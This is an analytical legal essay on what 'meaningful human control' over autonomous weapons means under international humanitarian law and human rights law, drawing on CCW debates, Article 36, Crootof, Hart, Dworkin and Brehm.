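# Meaningful human control over the use of force under different legal frameworks

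## Meaningful human control and the bodies of law that govern force

"Meaningful human control" is the phrase diplomats, lawyers and campaigners most often use for the role people must keep in using force when a weapon can select and strike targets by itself. It entered the debate in 2013, and since 2014 states have argued over it at meetings of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts or bans arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. No binding treaty defines the phrase. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the CCW's members have given their experts until 2028 to draft an instrument but have not yet decided whether it will be legally binding.

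Most of the debate over meaningful human control has concerned war, but states also use force in other settings, and the law differs between them. An infantry commander and a police officer may each lawfully order a lethal shot, but under very different conditions, and either could end up with a weapon that picks its own targets. The phrase "meaningful human control" is popular, but it may not be able to mean the same thing for both.

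### Weapons that select their own targets

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. This definition is close to the US Department of Defense's wording, and Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call it the standard view, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Human Rights Watch and many states share. It does not require artificial intelligence. The Harpy, an Israeli drone in military use since the 1990s, meets the definition with fairly simple electronics. A crew launches the drone towards an area where they expect enemy air-defence radars. It circles there until its receiver picks up a signal that matches a stored type of radar, then dives on the source and explodes. The crew chooses the area, the time and the kind of target, but no person chooses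 the particular radar.

Lundgren and Wood observe that missile interceptors, and even landmines, also fit the standard definition. They consider this breadth a weakness, and for some purposes it is, but it does make clear that the subject includes weapons that already exist. ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, from June 2026, describes such weapons as already in use and spreading fast.

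The CCW's experts adopted a narrower description by consensus on 4 September 2026. It covers a combination of weapons and technological components that, operating together, can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), points out that on a literal reading a sensor in a military network could fall within it merely because its data might feed a strike. What counts as "the weapon" could then change from one engagement to the next, which makes control over it hard to define. Because the description refers to loss of life, it would also seem to exclude a machine that only stuns or injures, although police use a good deal of such force and human rights law covers it.

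### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a commentary on British policy, argued for an obligation in international law to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control. In the law of war, an attack is an act of violence against the adversary, and it is the unit to which the targeting rules apply. The group wanted a person in control of each such act and considered control over a military operation as a whole insufficient. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) took the same position.

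Even in that first paper, Article 36 used the phrase in two ways, as Masoud Zamani noticed in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025). Article 36 urged the British government to commit itself to meaningful human control over attacks, which is a duty on the people who use weapons. A page later it urged the government not to develop systems that could attack without such control, which makes meaningful human control a test of which weapons are permitted.

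Article 36 (2015) told British politicians that "meaningful" control must be more than a person pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 paper by Heather Roff and Article 36's managing partner, Richard Moyes, bases this reasoning on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that someone who presses "fire" on a computer's cue, without understanding the situation, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. Roff and Moyes did not specify how much control would be enough. They wrote that the word "meaningful" mainly showed that the concept still needed a definition, which states and others would have to work out together.

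From the start, the debate drew on human rights law as well as the targeting rules of war. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, told the Human Rights Council that human rights require people to keep "meaningful control over weapons of war", as IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group* reported.

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread through the CCW's first meeting on autonomous weapons, in May 2014. Delegations from 87 countries attended. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control* records that Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported human control over individual attacks. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016) judges that the first influential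 use of the phrase was in the briefing paper Article 36 (2014) wrote for the meeting.

Crootof suggests that the phrase "meaningful human control" caught on partly because nobody could say exactly what was troubling about autonomous weapons, given how many automatic ones were already in service. Its vagueness also helped, because states could endorse it whether they thought it required a person's informed approval of every strike, a person who watches and can veto, or only the original programming. Crootof sees some merit in this, since states often agree on a loose principle first, such as the right to life, and argue about its content later.

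The looseness was also deliberate, if Roff's later account is right. In *Magnifying human confusion*, a 2024 essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Roff recalls Moyes privately describing the phrase as a "political concept" for getting states to the negotiating table. This account relies on one collaborator's memory, but it fits with a later paper in which Article 36 calls the phrase a "placeholder".

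As the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" spread, people often dropped its last three words. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* noted the gap and urged speakers to name the object of control. They might mean a weapon system, its "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets, or each attack. In the case of the Harpy drone, engineers tested it and a crew launched it, so the weapon as a whole is under a kind of control, but no one controls which particular radar it selects. Whether the attack is under control is debatable, because a commander who knows which radars operate in the area and how long the drone will circle can foresee fairly well what it will hit. People could agree on all of these facts and still disagree about whether the Harpy is under meaningful human control.

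### Three early lists of elements

Between 2014 and 2016, three groups tried to spell out what "meaningful human control" requires, and Crootof quotes all three. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a network of experts that campaigns for limits on military robots, proposed minimum conditions at the 2014 meeting. In 2015, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre reviewed what others had written and drew up a second list for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The group that coined the phrase, Article 36 (2016), then published its own key elements.

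| | ICRAC (2014) | CNAS (2015) | Article 36 (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Full awareness of the target area and its context, and the ability to perceive and react to changes since planning | Enough information about target, weapon and context to ensure that the action is lawful | Accurate information on the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use |
| Decision | Active thought about the attack, with time to weigh the target, the need for the attack and its likely side effects | Informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons | Timely human judgement and action |
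| Stopping the attack | A means to suspend or abort it rapidly | No separate requirement | A potential for timely intervention |
| Weapon and training | No separate requirement | A weapon designed and tested for effective control, and trained operators | Predictable, reliable and transparent technology |
| Accountability | No separate requirement | No separate requirement | Accountability to a certain standard |

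Every list requires an informed person who makes a real decision. Beyond that, the lists differ more than their shared vocabulary suggests. ICRAC requires "full" awareness and the ability to react to whatever has changed since planning. This comes close to requiring that someone watch the target until impact, a standard that a crew that has sent a Harpy over the horizon could hardly meet. CNAS has no abort requirement. Article 36 requires only the potential to intervene, and Roff and Moyes allowed that another machine might intervene and that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days.

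The three lists also relate to the law differently. CNAS requires operators to know whatever they need to know for their action to be legal, so the same wording requires different knowledge under different bodies of law. ICRAC names the matters for deliberation, and they are the ones a commander considers in war, such as the nature of the target and the incidental effects of the attack. Article 36's elements depend least on any particular body of law, because they match those that Roff and Moyes first set out for human control over technology in general and only then applied to force. None of the three lists deals with policing.

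Crootof doubts that such lists can end the argument, because under the CNAS version states would dispute "informed", "sufficient" and "properly trained" instead of "meaningful". At least some of those disputes have answers in existing law, because it already determines what a person must find out before using force.

### The bodies of law

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties fight once a conflict exists. It binds both sides equally, whoever started the war. Its main treaties are the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols of 1977, and many of the same rules bind states that have not joined the protocols through customary law. Under the rule of distinction, a party may direct attacks only at combatants, at civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and at military objectives such as tanks or arms depots.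 It may not attack other civilians, or fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. In human rights law, the word refers to a different comparison. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take constant care to spare civilians. They must do what is feasible to check the target, choose means that reduce the harm, and call off the attack if it proves unlawful.

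International human rights law protects individuals against states in peace and war, though how far it applies in battle has long been disputed. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966 forbids states to deprive anyone of life arbitrarily. Roughly, a killing by state agents is arbitrary when it has no basis in law, or when the force was unnecessary or out of proportion to the threat. The European Convention on Human Rights is stricter, requiring that lethal force be no more than absolutely necessary for one of a few listed aims, such as defending a person from unlawful violence. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the general position similarly, with force allowed only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and subject to duties of proportionality, precaution and accountability. The ICRC thinks that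 police use of autonomous weapons against people would probably break these rules. This is an expert reading but also an advocate's, since the ICRC was arguing for a ban on such weapons at the time.

A separate body of law, *jus ad bellum*, governs whether a state may use force against another state at all. The UN Charter prohibits such force, with two main exceptions: self-defence against an armed attack and action authorised by the Security Council. These rules apply to the state's decision to fight, while humanitarian law governs the choice of targets. Whether soldiers commit war crimes therefore depends on how they fight, not on whether their state was entitled to use force. An autonomous weapon that returned fire across a border could commit a government to hostilities that no official had chosen, even if it picked its targets well.

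The law of responsibility determines who answers for a breach. A state answers for the acts of its own organs, including its army and police, and of private groups under its direction or control. Individuals answer in criminal courts for war crimes they commit or order. Commanders may also answer for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, but Roff and Moyes point out that this applies only where they had "effective control" over those subordinates. "Control" therefore already has a technical meaning in this field, and it refers to power over people and organisations. Zamani warns against using a test of control designed for one purpose for another. Courts use effective control to attribute the acts of private groups to a state. Zamani compares making meaningful human control a battlefield standard to using that test to decide whether an individual aided a crime.

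### The sleeping soldier and the sleeping suspect

For the use of force against people, the most important legal distinction is between the conduct of hostilities and law enforcement. The conduct of hostilities is fighting between parties to an armed conflict, and the targeting rules of humanitarian law apply to it. Law enforcement is force that state agents use to keep order, make arrests or protect people, and human rights law applies to it. Which rules apply depends on the activity, not on whether soldiers or police carry it out. Soldiers who break up a riot in a town they occupy are enforcing the law, even if a war is being fought a few miles away.

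On the prevailing reading of humanitarian law, armed forces may attack an enemy soldier asleep in a barracks because he is a combatant who has not surrendered and is not wounded. Police may not kill a suspected murderer asleep in his flat, even with overwhelming evidence of his guilt, because he threatens nobody at that moment and they can arrest him. The soldier may be attacked because he belongs to a category, whereas force against the suspect would have to be justified by what he himself was doing at the time. Force that requires this kind of justification is called individuated.

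The contrast affects what a person can establish before activating a weapon. An officer who sends one against the barracks can confirm beforehand that the building houses enemy troops and that no civilians live there. Those facts can change later, but they exist when the officer makes the decision. Lethal force against the suspect would be justified only by a present threat to someone's life, and no such threat exists until he wakes and reaches for a gun.

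Even in war, a person's category does not always settle whether he may be attacked. A soldier who raises his hands or falls wounded gains protection at once, and an attacker can learn of this only by observing that soldier. Partly for this reason, the ICRC says in its working paper that it can hardly imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not carry a significant risk of violations. It is therefore debatable how much the two settings differ.

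### One meaning or several

On one view, meaningful human control means something different under each body of law. This view defines it as whatever human involvement makes a use of force lawful. Because lawfulness depends on the target's category for a military commander and on present threat for a police officer, the involvement required of each would differ.

A rival view holds that "meaningful human control" means the same thing under every body of law, and only what it requires varies. "Reasonable care", for example, requires different acts of a surgeon and a lorry driver, but few people would call the phrase ambiguous. Meaningful human control might likewise always require that a person understands the situation, makes the decision and answers for it, while the governing law determines how much understanding is enough and how close the decision must be to the moment force is used.

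Or the phrase may have no settled legal meaning, in which case the bodies of law cannot yet differ about it. The lack of a treaty definition, the disagreement among the early lists and Article 36's own word "placeholder" all suggest this. Türkiye's delegation came close to this position in September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, it recorded its understanding that references to control and human judgement in the CCW experts' text create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law.

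## When a different legal demand amounts to a different meaning

The law might demand more human control over weapons in one setting than in another, or "control" might refer to different things in the two settings. People easily confuse these claims, but only the second would give "meaningful human control" two meanings.

If only the demands vary, one treaty sentence could bind both soldiers and police, and a ruling about one could guide decisions about the other. But if the meanings vary, states could sign the same sentence and take on different duties, and applying a ruling from one field to the other would be misleading.

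### Concepts and conceptions

Legal philosophers have faced a similar problem with "justice", a word that people use confidently while disagreeing about what is just. In *Justice and Morality*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart divides the idea into a constant rule, to treat like cases alike and different cases differently, and a shifting criterion for which cases are alike. For poor relief the criterion is need, and for the power to make a will it is the capacity for rational decision. Hart compares this with "tall". A tall child may be the same height as a short man, but nobody thinks "tall" means something different for children than for men.

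Hart adds that people also dispute the criterion of justice within a single subject. The same goes for meaningful human control. ICRAC and CNAS disagreed about whether someone must be able to abort an attack. Both were writing about war, so their disagreement is no evidence that the meaning changes from one body of law to another.

John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, follows Hart in distinguishing the concept of justice from conceptions of it. A conception is a particular set of principles for assigning rights and dividing benefits. The concept is the role that all such sets share. People with opposed principles can agree that just institutions make no arbitrary distinctions between persons, because each interprets "arbitrary" by their own principles. Rawls said the distinction between concept and conception "settles no important questions".

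Ronald Dworkin applied the distinction between a concept and a conception to legal texts in a 1972 essay for The New York Review of Books. A parent tells the children not to treat others unfairly. The parent has examples in mind, but expects the children to apply the instruction to situations nobody has thought of, and would give up one of the examples if a child showed that it was wrong. This parent is appealing to the concept of fairness. A parent who told the children to settle hard cases by Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism would be laying down a particular conception of it. Dworkin argued that the US Constitution's ban on "cruel and unusual punishments" resembles the appeal to fairness, so a court can obey it only by deciding for itself what is cruel. In his view, such clauses are not really vague, and more detail would not make them more precise.

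If meaningful human control is a concept in this sense, a treaty could require it of armies and police forces in the same words and with the same meaning, and leave each to work out what it involves. Some evidence suggests that Article 36 intended this. Crootof notes that the group preferred "meaningful" to "appropriate" because it is general and not tied to a context. But Article 36 also called the phrase a placeholder, which suggests a conception that somebody still has to complete.

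On Dworkin's account, a group shares a concept only if its members agree on many standard cases, which they use as benchmarks for the hard ones. Crootof gives a clear case at each extreme. A trained, informed person who monitors and approves everything a weapon does has meaningful control, and an untrained, uninformed person who pushes a button whenever a red light comes on does not. A police lawyer would probably accept both judgments as readily as a military lawyer. But two cases are not many, and Crootof describes the grey area between them as wide.

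The lack of an agreed definition is a weaker objection. In a later essay for The New York Review of Books, Dworkin observed that people share the concept of a triangle by agreeing on how to tell whether something is one, but they don't share the concept of law in that way. They disagree about the right tests for law and are still arguing about law when they do.

### Two senses of "proportionality"

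Almost any two uses of a word share a concept if it is described abstractly enough. "Proportionality" in the law on force shows why a shared concept may not be enough to give them the same meaning.

In its report on an expert meeting about the use of force in armed conflict, the ICRC explains how the principle of proportionality differs between humanitarian law and human rights law. Under humanitarian law, an attacker weighs civilian harm against military advantage, and harm to the lawful target does not count. Under human rights law, a state agent weighs the risk a person poses against the potential harm to that person and to bystanders. If the person poses no imminent threat of death or serious injury, lethal force is disproportionate, even where it is necessary to achieve the aim. Both laws count harm to bystanders, but a state agent under human rights law must avoid it as far as possible,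 while an attacker under humanitarian law must avoid only excessive harm.

If an enemy soldier is asleep in a barracks with no civilians for miles around, a military lawyer would have no objection to a strike on grounds of proportionality, because it would cause no civilian harm. A human rights lawyer who applied the police standard would call a lethal strike disproportionate, because the sleeping man poses no threat. They could agree on every fact and both be right, because they are answering different questions.

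Michael Schmitt, a professor of international law, follows the word through further bodies of law in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Françoise Hampson*.

| Body of law | What proportionality limits | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian law, for attacks | Expected harm to civilians and civilian objects | The concrete and direct military advantage anticipated |
| Human rights law, for force against a person | Harm to that person and to bystanders | The threat the person poses |
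| Law on resort to force, for self-defence | The type and amount of force a state uses | What it takes to prevent an imminent armed attack or repel a current one |
| Law of state responsibility, for countermeasures | Otherwise unlawful measures, short of force, against a state that broke its obligations | The injury suffered, the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake |

Schmitt warns lawyers not to assume that "proportionality" has a single meaning. One of the mistakes Schmitt says can follow is the belief that a state defending itself may use only about as much force as the attacker did. Comparison with the original wrong belongs to the rules on countermeasures and reprisals. In self-defence, a state may use the force it needs to stop the attack, which can be more or less than the attacker used.

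The formula that harm must not be excessive for its purpose covers every row of the table. But commanders and police officers also need to know whose harm counts and what to weigh it against, and they can't work out either from the formula.

### A stable meaning with varying demands

"Reasonable care" is different. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, another chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart describes due care as a "variable standard" requiring precautions that avert substantial harm without too great a sacrifice of other interests. Stopping to look and listen at a crossing is normally a small burden on a driver, but it may be too great when the passenger is bleeding to death on the way to hospital. The driver's duty changes, but the court still compares the risk of harm with the burden of avoiding it.

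What proportionality demands also varies within humanitarian law. Gillard (2018), in a Chatham House paper, contrasts carefully planned attacks, where staff have time to estimate incidental harm, with attacks that troops launch in the heat of battle. The same rule applies to both, and only its application differs. Between humanitarian law and human rights law, however, the meaning of "proportionality" changes.

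Hart thought lawyers should not presume that a term means the same in every rule of a legal system. He criticised the jurists' "heaven of concepts", which has such uniformity and where nobody interprets a term in light of what is at stake.

### Three tests

Comparing "reasonable care" with "proportionality" suggests three tests for "meaningful human control".

In the blank test, one writes a single definition with a blank for "the applicable law" and checks whether filling in the blank produces what each body of law demands. "Proportionality" passes only with a definition such as "the harm that the applicable law counts must stay within the limit that the applicable law sets", which has almost no content outside the blank. "Meaningful human control" could pass in the same way if it were defined as whatever human involvement the applicable law requires. The test is therefore informative only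 if the definition has some content of its own.

*What Level of Human Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems is Required*, a 2018 post from the European Society of International Law, argues that states should look for the "legally required level of human control". The norms that bind each actor would set that level, starting with whoever operates the weapon, whether a soldier or a police officer. This comes close to defining meaningful human control as whatever control the applicable law requires. But the post also insists that people make the legal judgements in real time whenever force is used. That requirement stays the same across legal frameworks, and many military lawyers would reject it.

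In the dispute test, a military lawyer and a human rights lawyer disagree about whether a weapon was under meaningful human control, and each then states which law they have in mind. If they still disagree, they hold rival conceptions of one thing. If the disagreement disappears, as it does over the sleeping soldier, they were making different claims that can both be true. This does not prove that the phrase is ambiguous, because "tall for a child" and "short for a man" can also both be true of the same person. The blank test is then needed to determine whether one rule explains both uses.

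A dispute about when killing is lawful is also separate from a dispute about what control means. Dill argues in *Towards a Moral Division of Labour between IHL and IHRL* that humanitarian law and human rights law differ on when one person may lawfully kill another. Other scholars, including Helen Duffy, do not accept that the norms conflict. Even if Dill is right, the two bodies of law could differ on whether a soldier may shoot and still have the same standard for whether the soldier is in control of the shot.

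The carry-over test is whether approval of an arrangement of people, weapon and information under one law also counts under another. For example, a driver who is slow and alert enough for a street full of children is careful enough for the same street when it is empty. When approval carries over in one direction like this, the stricter setting probably demands more of the same thing. Approval on proportionality does not carry over from war to policing, because a finding that civilian harm would not be excessive does not show whether a suspect threatens anyone.

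This test can be applied to *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Musco Eklund, 2020), a report for the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The report collects the elements that recur in proposals for meaningful human control, such as understanding the weapon and its environment, and then adds what the right to life in the European Convention would require. These additions include rules in national law, an assessment of absolute necessity, procedural duties and the ability to tell which body of law applies. If they only add to the original list, whoever satisfies the longer list also satisfies the shorter one. But "understanding the environment" might mean knowing where the civilians are in war and knowing what a suspect is doing in policing. An operator could then satisfy the longer list for policing and still lack the information an attack in war requires.

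### What the person is supposed to control

All three tests can mislead if nobody has specified what must be controlled. Suppose a defence ministry and a police complaints body both endorse the sentence "armed robots must remain under meaningful human control". The ministry means control over the weapon, which engineers have tested and a crew can switch off, while the complaints body means control over each shot. A sentry gun that fires by itself at anyone who crosses a fence could satisfy the ministry but not the complaints body, so the two only appear to agree.

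Disagreement can also be only apparent. Musco Eklund contrasts the United States with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations. On the US view, people can make the necessary legal assessments before they activate a weapon, and a weapon that then selects targets carries out their decision. On the Campaign's view, the same weapon lacks meaningful human control because human control ended at deployment. Both could accept that a person chose to launch the weapon and that nobody chose the particular target. The United States is describing control over the decision to use force, while the Campaign is describing control over the selection of targets. Once they make that distinction, they still disagree about which of the two the law should require a person to control.

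Failing to specify what is being controlled also distorts comparisons between war and policing. Under humanitarian law, as Schmitt notes, a single attack may consist of several strikes. Human rights law requires an assessment of the force used against each person. Someone who concludes that control is looser in war may therefore be comparing one decision about twelve munitions with twelve decisions about one bullet each. "Control" could mean the same thing in both cases, namely that a person knows the relevant facts, decides whether to use force and can stop it.

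Even control over "the attack" can mean different things. Crootof lists separate aspects that people may control to different degrees: why someone is a target, how, when and where force is applied, and who suffers harm. What a person controls also depends on rank, since the commander who sets the rules of engagement controls something different from the soldier who carries out an order. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing "control" with "command", partly because "control" fits badly with delegation to subordinates who have autonomy. The change seems to shift the focus from the single attack towards the operation, which Article 36 coined the original phrase to prevent.

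### Whether cyber operations need their own standard

Crootof also considers cyberattacks, which can move faster than people can react. Militaries therefore have reason to want automatic or even autonomous defences, and attackers who face such defences may need autonomous weapons too. Crootof argues that requiring human approval for every action would be a dangerous impediment, and asks whether meaningful human control should have a different standard in cyberspace, but leaves the question open.

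A cyber operation that amounts to an attack in an armed conflict falls under the same targeting rules as an air strike. If lawyers accept less human approval for cyber operations, the reason is speed, which matters equally for a battery that intercepts missiles before its crew has noticed them. The cyber case therefore looks like Gillard's contrast between planned and hurried attacks, where the demands of one rule vary with the circumstances. When police act against criminal hackers in peacetime, the governing law changes as well as the circumstances, so anyone asking for "the cyber standard" has to specify which law they mean.

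*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) defines meaningful human control as a weighted score for how well the deploying state understands a system, can predict it, can override it in real time, has time to intervene and can audit its decisions afterwards. This treats control as a single quantity that varies by degree. The threshold for meaningful control is the paper's own normative choice, which no court has adopted. The paper also reports finding no published study of how much weight each dimension deserves, so setting the weights involves the same judgement that the word "meaningful" left open.

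### Whether to leave the phrase vague

Crootof defends leaving the meaning of "meaningful human control" partly open. The accepted bans on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering are just as imprecise. They rule out extreme cases and leave room for disagreement in good faith. For example, when campaigners argued that the first ban already outlawed anti-personnel mines, the United States replied that self-deactivating mines were not always unlawful. Crootof expects states to clarify meaningful human control in the same way, by applying it when they review new weapons. Hart's general argument supports this, because legislators who fix every detail in advance are deciding "in the dark" about cases they cannot yet foresee.

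Crootof does set a limit, which she calls an interpretive floor: no reading of "meaningful human control" may weaken the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. In her view, ICRAC's conditions fail this test, because requiring full awareness of the target area and a means to abort would rule out many ordinary projectiles. A commander might then have to send a piloted bomber instead of a more accurate guided munition, at greater risk to the crew and to civilians. All the rules in Crootof's floor come from humanitarian law. A floor for policing would have to include absolute necessity, so the floor also depends on which law applies.

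The opposing argument is that a vague term does harm in a field that already has rules. Crootof quotes the chair's report on the CCW's 2015 meeting, where several states found the concept "too vague, subjective and unclear". The report also contains a warning that using the concept as a legal criterion could make targeting law ambiguous. Musco Eklund concluded in 2020 that the concept was still too poorly defined to be a basis for regulation. *“New” Challenges for Future C2* (2025) still describes standards that range from direct human oversight to control through programming, much the same spread as Crootof found nine years earlier.

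In *Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept*, Kakko (2022) argues that the rival terms states prefer mean essentially the same thing, since they all refer to the role of the human, and that states should settle on one and move on to regulation. But terms that all refer to the human role can still differ in meaning. Every use of "proportionality", for example, refers to a limit on harm, yet the uses differ in ways that affect how cases are decided.

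On Hart's account, the standard of reasonable care works because courts review what people did and their rulings gradually give it content. Human rights courts do this for killings by police, but courts examine individual attacks in war far less often, and armies usually keep their weapon reviews confidential. If states adopted "meaningful human control" and left it vague, judges might give it detailed content for policing while each army decided for itself what the phrase meant in war. The phrase could then acquire two meanings through use, even if it had only one when states adopted it.

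## Control over attacks in armed conflict

The targeting rules in humanitarian law do not use the phrase "human control". Any legal requirement for such control must follow from duties that people can perform only when they have certain information and can act on it in time. These duties are detailed enough to show roughly how much a commander may leave to a machine, although lawyers disagree about what some of them require after a weapon is launched.

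### Duties before and after launch

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, assigns legal duties to everyone who plans, decides on or carries out an attack, rather than to weapons. In a modern army, that can include many people, from the officer who compiles a target list to the crew that launches the weapon.

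People can perform most of these duties before launch. Checking that a target is military requires information about it, and judging proportionality requires an estimate of both the civilian harm and the military advantage. Choosing the least harmful weapon also requires knowing how each one behaves where it will be used.

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack is harder to reconcile with a weapon that operates without human supervision. The duty applies if "it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Only someone who is still receiving information can notice this, and they can act on it only if they can still stop the weapon. Nobody considers artillery unlawful because a gunner cannot recall a shell, but it would be strange if an army could avoid the duty by choosing not to monitor its attacks.

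In *Defending the Boundary*, a study for the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights, Brehm (2017) argues that a state could not excuse a mistaken strike by pointing out that its personnel were far removed from the choice of target, if they were unaware of the mistake because the state had failed to take care. Brehm cites the ICRC's commentary on the 1977 Protocol, which calls for even greater caution when an attacker is too far away to observe the target. William Boothby, a specialist in targeting law whom Brehm also cites, does not accept that precautions become unfeasible merely because a machine chooses the target. But he allows that planners may sometimes be able to make the assessments in advance, if they know the pattern of civilian life in the area.

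### How much violence one attack can cover

These duties apply to each attack, so what counts as one attack determines how often people must perform them. If a crew sends a loitering drone over a district for six hours and it finds and destroys five radars, the crew may have carried out one attack or five.

Lawyers faced a similar question about landmines. Many held that an attack occurs whenever a mine directly endangers someone, but they did not settle when that danger begins. Brehm explains that the answer matters greatly for autonomous weapons. If the drone endangers a radar only when it detects or selects that radar, the strike on each radar is a separate attack, and somebody has to verify the target and weigh the harm five times. Brehm thinks this would leave little or no room for autonomous weapons. If the danger begins when the crew activates the drone, there is one attack, and the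 crew can make its assessments once.

Boulanin and colleagues say the attack begins when the drone is activated, because anything in the area that fits its target profile is in danger from then on, even before the sensors find it. This seems the more natural reading, but it sets no limit on an attack's area or duration, so a drone that searched a whole province for a month would still be carrying out a single attack.

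A larger attack can also change the result of the proportionality test. Suppose four of the five radars are in uninhabited countryside and the fifth is beside a hospital, where a strike would probably kill thirty civilians. If each radar is a separate attack, the military advantage of destroying the fifth probably cannot justify thirty deaths. If all five belong to one attack, a commander could weigh those deaths against the advantage of disabling the district's entire air defence, and might find them acceptable.

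The 1977 Protocol prohibits an extreme form of this reasoning by barring attackers from bombarding several clearly separate military objectives in a town as if they were one. Brehm also mentions a proposal to let attackers weigh a series of targets together only when they are close in time and place. The organisation Article 36 argued in 2016 that the law cannot function unless an attack has some boundaries. No treaty sets those boundaries in hours or square kilometres.

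Work from 2026 suggests that these boundaries are becoming harder to draw. Aurel Sari's point about military networks also applies to the question of when an attack begins. If software uses whichever sensor and launcher are available, there may be no single moment of activation. *Meaningful Human Command* proposes a change from "control" to "command". If that change led lawyers to treat a whole operation as the legal unit, one human decision could cover far more violence.

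### Targeting by category

A commander who activates a weapon that finds its own targets assumes that, while the weapon is active, everything in a given area that matches the target profile is a lawful target that can be struck without excessive civilian harm. Humanitarian law can allow machine selection because this assumption is sometimes correct. The law permits attacks on military objectives and combatants as categories, and members of some categories produce similar sensor readings.

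The statement is easiest to support for objects that are military by nature, such as warships and incoming missiles, which Boulanin and colleagues give as examples. Brehm accepts that a weapon could "arguably" treat anything with the shape and heat signature of an enemy tank as a lawful target if the weapon's range and operating time are suitably restricted. A bridge, by contrast, becomes a military objective only through its use, location or purpose. It may become a civilian object again, with no change in appearance, when an army stops moving supplies across it. For such targets, Boulanin and colleagues think a commander's assumption cannot remain valid throughout the weapon's operation without real-time control over the surroundings.

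Under the Protocol, any object, even a tank, is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Brehm notes that states considered listing categories of lawful targets, as an ICRC draft of 1956 had envisaged, but rejected the idea in the 1970s in favour of this definition. Belonging to a category such as tanks therefore supports a presumption that an object is a lawful target, but that presumption weakens as the area of the attack grows and time passes.

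The presumption is even weaker for people. A sensor can measure a body's heat and shape, but whether the person is a fighter, a farmer or a soldier who is surrendering depends on conduct and context. The ICRC expressed doubts in 2026 about weapons aimed at people, partly because of this difficulty. Brehm cites the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues that recognising surrender requires interpreting human intentions, and that armies would have to keep autonomous weapons on a "tight leash" to leave enemies a chance to surrender. Humanitarian law permits targeting both tanks and soldiers by category, but it therefore gives machines much more latitude in targeting tanks.

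### Brehm's standard for hostilities

Brehm proposes a minimum level of control for fighting between parties to a conflict. People would have to exercise active and constant control over every individual attack, where "constant" means "continuous or at least frequent, periodic". They would also have to limit each attack in space and time so that they can recognise changes and adjust soon enough. Outside hostilities, Brehm would require a person to be actively engaged in every use of force.

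How often people need to check on an attack depends on how tightly they have limited it. An hourly check may be enough for a drone searching for warships in an empty stretch of sea, but a drone over a street market would need more frequent checks because a great deal can change there in five minutes. Brehm does not specify an interval, and a single one is unlikely to suit both cases.

The legal basis for the standard is the duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians, together with the duty to call off an attack that proves unlawful. Brehm says only that it "arguably" follows from these duties. This caution is justified because the Protocol requires constant care but does not mention constant control. An army might claim that it took such care by testing a weapon thoroughly and planning its use well.

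Other scholars have tried to fill this gap. Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, whom Brehm follows on several points, read constant care as a duty to exercise human discretion continuously. Peter Margulies derives a duty of "dynamic diligence" from the rule on precautions. This duty does not require anyone to approve the machine's choices beforehand, but people must restrict how long and how widely the machine operates alone and reassess it frequently. Brehm's minimum is close to Margulies's duty.

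Such a standard can permit ordinary missiles. Brehm observes that even Lieblich and Benvenisti's view would not outlaw cruise missiles whose independent flight is sufficiently limited in space and time. The standard therefore avoids much of the trouble Crootof found with ICRAC's conditions.

### Three kinds of control

Boulanin and colleagues set out three kinds of measures that an army can combine:

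- Limits on the weapon's use cover the type of target, the area, the operating time and the effects. They include fail-safe mechanisms, such as self-destruction if the weapon leaves its area.
- Control over the environment means using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping civilians out with barriers, warnings and exclusion zones.
- Control through human–machine interaction means that people supervise the weapon and can intervene or switch it off.

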